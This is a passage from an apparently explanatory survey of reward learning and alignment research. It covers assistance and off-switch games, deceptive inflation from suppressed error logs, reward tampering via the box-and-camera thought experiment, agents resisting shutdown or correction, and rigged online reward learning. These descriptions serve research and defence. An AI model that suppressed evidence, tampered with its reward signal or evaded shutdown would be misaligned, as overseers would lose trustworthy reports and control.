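Another error in φ concerns why people choose what they do. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this example to show why an assistant has to separate what people value for itself from what they value for its results. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice loves them, but look for a healthier kind of ice cream if that is what she loves.

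A common way to learn rewards is to show people pairs of short clips and assume that they prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also consider where each clip is heading. A clip that ends with the agent about to succeed looks good even if it has earned nothing yet. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge this way, and the clips show single steps from a shared starting point, the learned reward for each state equals its long-term value, apart from a constant. (The comparisons must also link all the states together.)

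They use a three-state example to show how much damage an error in the learned reward can do. The agent starts in a waiting state worth 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone worth −1 and then a large prize, and then it has to wait again. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000 and each wait lasts 100 steps on average. An agent that keeps going for the prize earns about 999 points every 102 steps, or 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it values the stepping stone at 50. Going for the prize then appears to earn 10.3 per step, while staying on the stepping stone appears to earn 50. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

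The paper proves that any fixed degree of confusion between reward and value causes this failure once the prize is large enough and the wait long enough. Potential shaping, described earlier, is safe because the agent gains a bonus for entering a good position and loses it on leaving. Here the agent receives the bonus again for every step it stays.

The theorem covers only this example, but agents have failed in much the same way in practice. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely, collecting learned reward. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could make an agent avoid being shut down. If its owner wants it to shut down, and it receives learned reward for steps toward shutdown, the agent gets more reward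 by staying just short of shutdown than by shutting down.

### The assistance game

So far the robot has only interpreted what a person does. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a model in which the person and the robot act together. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014.

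The game has two players, a person and a robot, in a shared environment. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the person's action, the robot's action and θ. Only the person knows θ. They try to maximise the expected discounted total of this reward.

If the person follows a fixed policy π_H, the robot's side of the game is a POMDP whose hidden part is θ. After each action by the person, the robot updates its belief:

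b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, θ, π_H)

The person's policy serves as the observation model, so the robot can learn from the person's actions without a reward reading. Approval is only evidence about the hidden reward θ, and the robot gains nothing from it otherwise. Unlike a gauge, the person may also choose actions partly to teach the robot.

In this framework, the value of information determines when the robot should ask, watch or wait, so these choices need no separate rules. Suppose the robot gives bed A a probability p of at least 0.5, and its owner answers questions correctly 80% of the time. Without asking, the robot expects to earn p points a day. One answer raises this to 0.8 if p is lower, but adds nothing if p is higher, because the robot would water bed A whatever the owner said. A question is therefore worth 0.3 points a day at p = 0.5 and 0.1 at p = 0.7. With ten days left and p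 = 0.7, it is worth 1 point in total, well above the 0.2 points lost by interrupting the owner.

The same trade-off applies to watching a person. If the robot spends a day watching its owner choose a bed, it does no watering that day, but its reward on each later day rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This increases its total reward if at least three days remain, including the day spent watching.

### The off-switch game

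Waiting matters most when the robot is about to do something it can't undo. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied a robot with three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person decide whether to switch it off. If U is the true reward of the action, and being off is worth 0, the gain from letting a perfectly rational person decide is

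E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is again the value of information, where the observation is the person's decision. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the robot plans to dig up an old shrub. Digging it up is worth 1 if its owner wants it gone and −1 if not. The table shows the expected reward for different levels of confidence that the owner wants it gone.

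| Robot's confidence | Dig at once | Defer to an owner who is always right | Defer to an owner who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With a perfect owner, deferring is worth 0.50 more than digging when the robot has no idea, 0.05 more when it is 95% sure, and no more when it is certain. With an owner who sometimes errs, the robot stops deferring once it is more than 90% sure. The robot leaves the switch alone only because it is uncertain, so its incentive to do so weakens as it learns.

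If the robot's confidence is justified, it should follow its own judgment, since a robot that is right 95% of the time has little reason to obey someone who is right 90% of the time. But the robot relies on its own estimate of how often it is right, and that estimate may be too high.

### Confident and wrong

Suppose that when the robot is 95% sure its owner wants the shrub gone, the owner actually does only half the time. Digging then earns 0 on average, while deferring to the 90% owner would earn 0.40. The robot digs anyway, so it ignores the owner when it most needs correcting.

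*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the true goal is among the robot's hypotheses. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, then the robot places the last.

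Suppose the person wants the squat shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people pick any useful move without thinking about how it will interpret them. A person who wanted the tall shape would have put a block there half the time, so the move only doubles the odds on the squat shape. If the robot first assigned the squat shape a probability of 0.2, it now assigns 0.33, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have been convinced that they wanted the tall shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the tall shape, neither move can stop it from building that shape. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, because both moves are equally rational for someone who wants the tall shape.

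Their solution is a robot that expects the person to consider how it will react. Someone who wants the tall shape does best to start on top, since the robot will then almost certainly finish correctly. A block at the side therefore signals the squat shape, and the robot becomes certain of it whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't reduce the reward. The robot can also work out its response quickly in these games.

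The proof assumes that the person knows the convention, and the tests were calculations on the block example, not trials with people. Someone who wants the tall shape but doesn't think about signals may well start at the side. This robot will then build the squat shape with complete confidence, whereas the original robot would have built the tall one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive, so people have more control over it. I find that persuasive for someone who has learned how the robot reacts, but less so for someone using it for the first time.

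Two other methods can keep a robot responsive to people. The designer can make it doubt its own model, and do nothing, when a person does something that none of its hypotheses predicts. The designer can also have it assume that people's wishes can change. If it assumes a 10% chance each night that the owner changes their mind about the shrub, it can never start the day more than 90% sure of what the owner wants. Both methods depend on the designer allowing enough doubt at the outset, and neither helps when a wrong hypothesis explains everything the person does.

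### Do assistants learn to watch and ask?

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) tested whether such behaviour appears without being programmed. They trained two neural networks together on a small grid with ten objects of two kinds. Only one network, the principal, was given the kind to collect. During a task, the other network, the assistant, received no reward from which it could infer the kind.

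When the principal lost 0.4 points for every move, the principal and assistant together earned 3.6 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the principal alone and 4.0 for a pair whose assistant knew the target from the start. The assistant collected most of the reward, which suggests that the principal made a few informative moves and then left the assistant to collect the rest. When the assistant had no memory of what it had seen, the pair earned only 2.0. In other versions of the task, the assistants learned to seek information and ask questions. Woodward and colleagues also replaced the principal with real people, who scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone.

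Those tasks had only two possible goals, while a Minecraft game built by Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The assistant can do some jobs, such as digging the foundation, with little idea of the plan, but it has to know much more before it adds decorations.

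An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell, and another predicts the person's next action. A search program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures. In training, the system can check its predictions against the real plan, but it never sees the plan when it is helping someone.

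AssistanceZero built 26% of the house when helping a simulated person who built somewhat like a human, and it reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3% and saved about four actions. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that after they removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

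These results show that an assistant can handle an enormous number of possible goals and learn from corrections. They don't test the objection about confidence, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and nobody needed to stop an assistant that was sure of the wrong plan. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare their assistant with one trained fully on human preferences, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

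Theory suggests that some of the difficulty will remain however good the algorithms are. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. In each round, the person has a new wish and takes an action, and the assistant responds knowing only that action. Suppose there are ten possible wishes, three buttons to press and five ways to help. The pair has to settle which button the person presses for each wish and which help the assistant gives for each button, and there are more than 7 million combinations.

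They give fast algorithms that in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of what the best combination would have earned. The total shortfall from that 63% grows like T^(3/4) over T rounds, or like √T if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so many real pairs could do better. But it holds even though the assistant in this model sees the reward after every round and the person also follows an algorithm.

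### When the person sees only part of what happened

A person can judge only what they see or can infer. Lang and colleagues studied what a learner gets from such judgements if it assumes that the person saw everything. It learns the apparent value of each course of action, which is its expected value according to the person's beliefs:

apparent value = E[true value | what the person saw]

The assistant that installs software can also suppress error messages. Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 points, failure is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. Suppressing errors loses 1 point whether or not the installation works. Installing with errors visible is then worth 1 point on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0.

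The person sees only a log, where a success looks the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors. An open failure leaves an error message, which the person values at −4, but a suppressed failure leaves a blank. If the person thinks a blank has a 10% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means that the assistant didn't try, they value it at −0.5. Suppressing errors therefore looks 1.75 points better on average, although it is actually 1 point worse. It looks better whenever the person puts the chance of a hidden failure below 80%.

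Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the assistant makes the person overestimate its work by more than the best policy would, and so looks better. An overly suspicious person causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, and the person takes silence to mean that nothing happened, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the person doesn't want to read. This is overjustification, in which the assistant gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step.

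They prove that at least one of these problems must occur whenever no policy both looks best and is best. The proof assumes that the state fully determines what the person sees.

Telling the learner what the person could see, and what they would have believed, can help. In four small simulated tests, this correction led to the best policy three times, while the uncorrected method failed every time. The remaining failure came from the ambiguity described earlier, where two kinds of success leave the same log. One of the three successes was lucky, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. In the case of the long logs, the feedback does contain enough information to settle the values that matter. Small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the learned values. The hard part is finding out what a real person believes about thousands of lines of activity that they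 never saw. (Preference training of language models, discussed later, faces the same problem.)

### When a helpful assistant hides something

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that an assistant in an assistance game sometimes has reason to keep information from the person, even though it tries to maximise the true reward.

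In the first example, an assistant can switch on a log that reveals installation errors. The installation works half the time. The person must decide whether to run an experiment that earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without the log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person doesn't run it. With the log, the person runs it only when the software works, and the person and assistant earn 0.5 on average, so the best assistant switches logging on.

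Interference, in their definition, means choosing an action that gives the person less information, in Blackwell's sense, than another available action with the same effects.

An assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it knows something that it can't say. Suppose a person asks for a list of available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the computer. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is remove the ones that won't work. Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere if it has no private information or can freely tell the person everything. Whether removing versions counts as interference also depends on whether we take the assistant's policy into account. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work learns more from the shorter list than from the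 full one. If we judge interference by the whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, without interference.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. In another example, someone is choosing between two similar computers. The assistant makes one look like a different type, watches which one the person picks, and uses what it learns in more important decisions later. This loses a little now but gains more later. The assistant doesn't need to do this if both sides can communicate freely, or if the person is willing to use a choice as a code, though few people would think of doing that.

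The last reason, that people make mistakes, still applies when communication is free. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4 on average. A noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses correctly 98% of the time with the summary. With the manual, the same person is right 99.9% of the time when the better setting is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. The expected reward is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant should offer the summary. The difference is small and depends on the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake.

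Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping task with five products, varying how much the assistant knew and how well the person chose. Each product's value was the sum of one number the person could see and another that only the assistant might see. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product, which meant the assistant made the choice. When the person was more rational, hiding too many products kept the person's knowledge from informing the choice. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing.

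All these assistants share the person's goals completely. But someone who finds an item missing from a list can't tell whether the assistant left it out to help or because it had learned to look good. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show when they have withheld something and let the user override that decision.

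## Can an agent confuse the signal with the reward, or tamper with its evidence?

An assistant that hides error messages changes what a person sees, and an agent can similarly distort its own sensors' readings. An agent trying to maximise a sensor's reading can either improve what the sensor measures or interfere with the sensor. Interfering is tampering because it changes the evidence about the reward without changing what the reward depends on.

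Reward tampering is also called wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking in which the agent manipulates the measurement itself. The boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon for points hacked its reward without tampering with it, because the game counted those points as programmed.

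### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent may tamper even if its designers reward the right thing. In their thought experiment, the designers have a magic box that always accurately displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience how its actions affect that reward.

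Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may equal the number on the box, or it may equal the number the camera sees. If the agent starts out 99% sure of the box hypothesis, it will still be 99% sure after a million readings, because both hypotheses predict every reading correctly.

*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation, explains how an agent can use a sheet of paper to test the two hypotheses. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it drops the box hypothesis.

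Improving the world is now only one way to get a 1 in front of the camera, and it is usually harder than using paper. Once the paper is up, the remaining risk for the agent is that something will damage the camera or that people will take the paper down. More energy and materials can always reduce that risk a little further. The article concludes that a sufficiently capable agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its camera, and leave none for people.

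*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that if one act of tampering fixes every later reward at a high enough level, tampering beats every plan without it. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that earns 0.6 at every step collects a discounted total of 60. If it instead spends ten steps rewiring the camera for no reward and then receives 1 at every step forever, it collects about 90.

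The paper test can settle what the reward is only for an agent that assumes the number it receives is its reward. An agent that treats the number as evidence about its reward can instead conclude that the box shows the true reward and the paper corrupted the reading. This explanation and the camera hypothesis predict the same readings with or without the paper, so no test can distinguish them. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that no observation can refute the idea that people wanted the reward itself to be sent.

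The agent's choice then depends on its prior probabilities. Suppose the box shows 0.6 while the agent works and 0.5 if it covers the camera and stops working. An agent that is 99% sure the box is what matters values covering the camera at 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.505, which is less than 0.6, so it keeps working. It would cover the camera if it gave the camera hypothesis a probability above 20%.

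### What the argument assumes

In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen goes through six assumptions and describes cases where most of them fail.

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent works out where its reward comes from at least as well as people would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | Agents designed to be pessimistic |
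| It doesn't start out nearly certain of the box hypothesis | Chess programs, for which "I get reward for winning" is by far the simplest explanation |
| Testing is cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Its actions could give it lasting control of the signal | Agents confined to a sealed room |
| It would defeat people who tried to stop it | Agents not much more capable than people |

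The last two assumptions are needed only for the catastrophe. The others are enough to give the agent a reason to test its camera, and a rough calculation shows how they interact. Suppose the test uses up one step and loses 0.6 points. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then earn 1 instead of 0.6 on each of T later steps. With probability p on the camera hypothesis, the test is worthwhile if

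p × 0.4 × T > 0.6

For testing to be worthwhile, the agent needs to care about more than 150 later steps if p = 0.01, and more than 1.5 billion if p is one in a billion. An agent that cares about only five rewards would test only if p were above 0.3.

Designers could therefore try to make p very small. This happens naturally in chess, where a model of the computer running the game is much more complicated than the rules. But an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers can represent the camera hypothesis with little added complexity. One of the interviewers suggests putting sheets of paper in front of the camera during training, to teach the agent that such readings don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need a way to mark those readings as false, such as pressing a button. The camera hypothesis would then need only a small change, to "the number the camera sees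 unless someone presses the button". Many such changes might make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to take seriously, and Cohen would like researchers to test this.

An agent can be designed so that the assumption about rational planning fails. Cohen has worked on an idealised agent that judges each plan by its worst outcome under any model the agent finds reasonably plausible, which discourages it from doing anything radically new.

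Lasting control matters to an agent that covers its camera, because people would notice and switch the agent off. One proposal from Hear This Idea puts the agent in a sealed room with the person who rewards it. The agent can only display text, and it cares only about rewards it receives before the door opens. It might still manipulate that person into giving undeserved rewards, but it would have no reason to influence what they did after leaving.

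Cohen expects that other advanced agents, if used as guards, would accept an offer to secure their rewards too. This assumes that the guards also want to control their rewards, so it doesn't apply to guards built some other way. The argument as a whole is strongest for an agent that plans far ahead, acts freely in the world and keeps learning what its reward is.

### Does training produce an agent that wants reward?

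*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the assumption that a neural network trained with reward will necessarily care about reward. Training uses reward to adjust the network, which makes the computations that led to the reward more likely in similar situations.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations active in those moments are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens them. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it will judge pressing it by the effect on rubbish. Pressing the button would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin, so the robot leaves the button alone. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their main goal.

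Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but Turner notes that the proofs rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise expected reward, would tamper.

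In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano argues that once a system understands the world well, training should favour a policy of choosing whatever the system expects to be rewarded, because that will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden adds that this is more likely if reward always differs slightly from any other goal the agent could have, since an agent that reasons about reward can then always do slightly better. Steve Byrnes answers that a small advantage may not decide the outcome, because other features of training can favour a different policy. He would soften Turner's claim to say that agents won't necessarily try to maximise reward.

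Cohen's reply in the interview is about agents that have to learn their goal as they go. An agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has to use something it observes, such as the score, to learn what to aim for. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. In Cohen's terms, an agent that simply wants to put rubbish away started out almost certain of the box hypothesis.

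The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Turner gives good reason to doubt that training on reward always produces an agent that seeks it, especially if the agent stops receiving reward after training. Cohen's argument still holds for agents that must keep reading their goal from a signal, and a hidden reward matters most for these agents.

Observed cheating doesn't settle the matter by itself. In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner describes nearly conceding that the original predictions about reward hacking were partly wrong, before deciding that they had never been about models that game a task's specification. A model can exploit a badly written test without caring about the signal that trained it. A comment on the essay proposes asking where on the causal chain from task to reward the model intervenes. (Experiments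 on trained language models, discussed later, try to measure what they are seeking.)

### Treating reward as evidence

One remedy is to build a value learner of the kind Dewey proposed. Everitt and Hutter tried this in 2016 with value reinforcement learning, in which an agent treats its reward signal as evidence about several reward hypotheses. It values an action a at

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_o B(o | s) Σ_θ C(θ | s, o) × R(s, θ)

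R(s, θ) is the true reward of state s if θ is correct. B(o | s) is the probability the agent assigns to seeing signal o in state s, including the effects of any tampering. C(θ | s, o) is its belief in θ after seeing o in state s, which it calculates as if the signal were always true.

This last feature defeats the purpose. After seeing o, the agent keeps only the hypotheses under which the state is worth exactly o, so the average of R(s, θ) over them is also o. The formula shrinks to

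V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_o B(o | s) × o

which is the expected signal. The agent therefore behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser.

In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent can keep the game neutral or lose on purpose, and can set its sensor to any reading. It gives probability 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses and sets its sensor to 1, the reading rules out the correct hypothesis and losing appears to be worth 1, so the agent loses on purpose.

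Their solution is a consistency condition. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, it gives every signal the same probability as an honest sensor would:

B(o | s) = C(o | s)

C(o | s) is the probability of signal o in state s if the sensor is accurate, averaged over the reward hypotheses. If the agent loses a game and makes the sensor always read 1, a reading of 1 has probability 1 under B but 1/3 under C, so the agent is not allowed to alter the sensor this way.

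For permitted actions, the average belief after the signal equals the belief before it:

Σ_o B(o | s) × C(θ | s, o) = C(θ)

The agent can still learn from the reading it actually gets, but it can't expect to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. Its value for an action becomes

V(a) = Σ_s P(s | a) Σ_θ C(θ) × R(s, θ)

The formula no longer includes the signal, so the agent has no incentive to tamper with it. When the sensor has not been tampered with, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

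Everitt and Hutter tested this on a toy problem with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the consistency condition restricted the other agent to honest sensors. The designers only had to compare two probabilities, without listing the ways of tampering or finding the sensor's condition inside the agent's model of the world.

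The condition can miss a faulty sensor. If the two chess hypotheses were equally likely, a sensor wired backwards would still satisfy the condition in the lost position, because readings of 1 and −1 would each still have a probability of ½. The agent gains nothing by reversing the wiring, but if the wiring were reversed by accident, the agent would learn the opposite of the truth.

The prior C(θ) is a harder problem. It has to make C agree with B wherever the sensor is honest, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this in general. They suggest working backwards from a few states where the sensor is known to be honest. In the toy problem, with ten reward hypotheses and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough. This again relies on trusted cases, like the neighbour's flower beds. They also don't know how well the method works if C and B agree only approximately. Their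 proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

### Steering what it learns

An agent that learns its reward while acting on it has many chances to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easy and worth 10 under the banker reward, while becoming a doctor is harder and worth 1 under the doctor reward.

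A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. It is unriggable if that expectation is the same under every policy, from any point onwards. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not choose. Which of these applies to the child depends on what the parents would say.

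| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each equally likely to be either career | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But if the parents would disagree, that choice still decides which goal the child adopts, so the answer doesn't reveal a fact that was already settled.

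If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose asking the mother loses 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 if it asks its father. It accepts a guaranteed loss to end up with the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

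Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that for any unriggable process they can construct an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of possible environments, with the same expected reward function and so the same best behaviour. The constructed process may reward something nobody intended. In the independent-parents example, when both parents would say "banker", one version rewards 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

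Unriggable learning can still lead an agent to behave badly. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward function is still equally likely to favor white or black, but losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

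They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where each step lost 0.1 points. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided asking either. Without an answer, it gave each career a probability of ½, so going straight for the banker's money seemed worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It earned −0.1 under the doctor reward, which it knew it would have learned by asking. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply to this agent, because an answer changes the goal it uses to judge its actions.

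To prevent rigging, Armstrong and colleagues define the reward by what would have happened under a fixed policy. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward someone will write down and seal in an envelope in an hour. It could write the reward itself, but it would gain nothing from the forgery if it were told to maximise what the person would have written had the agent never been switched on. The drawback is that designers have to settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

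### How the remedies compare

Everitt and colleagues compare several remedies using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward, though such a chain does not guarantee an incentive.

An agent can tamper with the program that calculates its reward or with the information that program uses. In an example of the first, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects the program if the robot comes by, but the robot can also set the rewards itself using two switches. An ordinary reward maximiser sets both switches to positive and collects rocks and diamonds.

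| Remedy | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge plans by the current program, and allow for how changing it would alter later behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | Resists correction |
| Judge plans by the current program, and ignore the effects of later changes | Leaves the switches alone, accepts correction and gathers diamonds | Doesn't prepare for a change of goal |
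| Learn the intended reward directly from the user | Visits the user early, then gathers diamonds | Needs a correct observation model |
| Use the reward the user would have set if the robot had followed a harmless policy | Predicts that reward and gathers diamonds | May ignore a real correction |

A robot that keeps a joint belief over θ and φ tries to learn the intended reward directly. The only incentive it can have regarding the user's data is to make that data more informative about the reward. But if φ is wrong, the robot can dismiss a genuine correction. The counterfactual method doesn't need φ, but it needs an accurate prediction of what the user would have done.

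Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns about the intended reward but ignores the effects of later changes to its learning method. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the method without the agent resisting. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns a related idea, judging plans by the current reward, into a practical learning algorithm.

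None of this stops the robot from taping a picture of a diamond to its camera. The causal analysis addresses this with Hibbard's proposal to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that remembers taping up the picture doesn't believe that it has found a diamond. But the designers have to interpret those beliefs correctly, which may be hard if the beliefs are the internal states of a neural network. Decoupled feedback instead lets the agent check a report from somewhere the tampering hasn't reached.

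The guarantees also depend on which arrows the designers leave out. For example, if other agents can read the robot's reward program, the robot might change the program to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues show that certain incentives are absent under their assumptions, but experiments are needed to test whether trained agents behave accordingly.

### When does an experiment become tampering?

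An experiment and a forgery both change what the agent sees. To see how they differ, suppose the watering robot has a perfectly accurate gauge and initially considers both beds equally likely to be the valuable one. Bed A is next to the tap, while carrying water to bed B loses 0.5 points. If the robot reads the gauge and waters the valuable bed, it earns 1 point when that bed is A and 0.5 when it is B, for an average of 0.75.

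The robot could instead stick a label reading "A" over the gauge. If it updates as though the label were a real reading, it becomes certain that bed A is the valuable one and expects to earn 1, but it earns 0.5 on average. If its observation model includes the label, it knows it would see "A" whichever bed is valuable, so its belief stays at even odds. It then expects to earn 0.5 from watering bed A, and it does better to leave the gauge uncovered.

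Everitt and Hutter make a similar comparison with looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look is tampering. An agent is manufacturing evidence if it can predict which way an action will move its belief about the reward.

Tampering can still mislead the agent when the average is unchanged. If the robot swaps the gauge's wires and forgets doing so, "A" and "B" remain equally likely, but each now points to the wrong bed. A signal is informative only if its probability depends on which reward hypothesis is true and the agent knows how its own action affected that probability.

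The agent can therefore use the sheet of paper in front of the camera as a legitimate test of how numbers reach it, since it knows what it wrote and can learn whether the camera reads the number. The paper becomes a forgery if the agent then counts the 1 on it as evidence that the world is good.

A bonus for exploring can create a similar incentive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a curious agent a noisy television and an action that changed the channel. The television supplied novelty unrelated to the task and drastically slowed the agent's learning.

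An agent can get accurate information in an unacceptable way. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent trying to learn what its user wants might interrogate the user by force. The answers could be true, and the agent could correctly use Bayes' rule to improve its beliefs. To rule this out, the reward hypotheses have to account for harm done to the user while the agent is still learning.

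## How do today's language models learn what is being rewarded?

Developers of large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, can't write a formula that picks out good answers, so they use explicit statistical methods to infer one from people's judgements. The model then trains on the resulting scores and may learn something about the process that produces them. It is harder to establish whether the model, like its developers, makes any inference about the reward.

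### Fitting a reward to comparisons

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces the problem developers face through the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and lost his food, water and daughter. Anyone who writes a reward by hand also risks getting what they specified instead of what they wanted. The usual alternative is to show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices.

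The standard assumption is that a person who sees prompt x prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

P(y₁ preferred | x, θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂, θ) − r(x, y₁, θ)))

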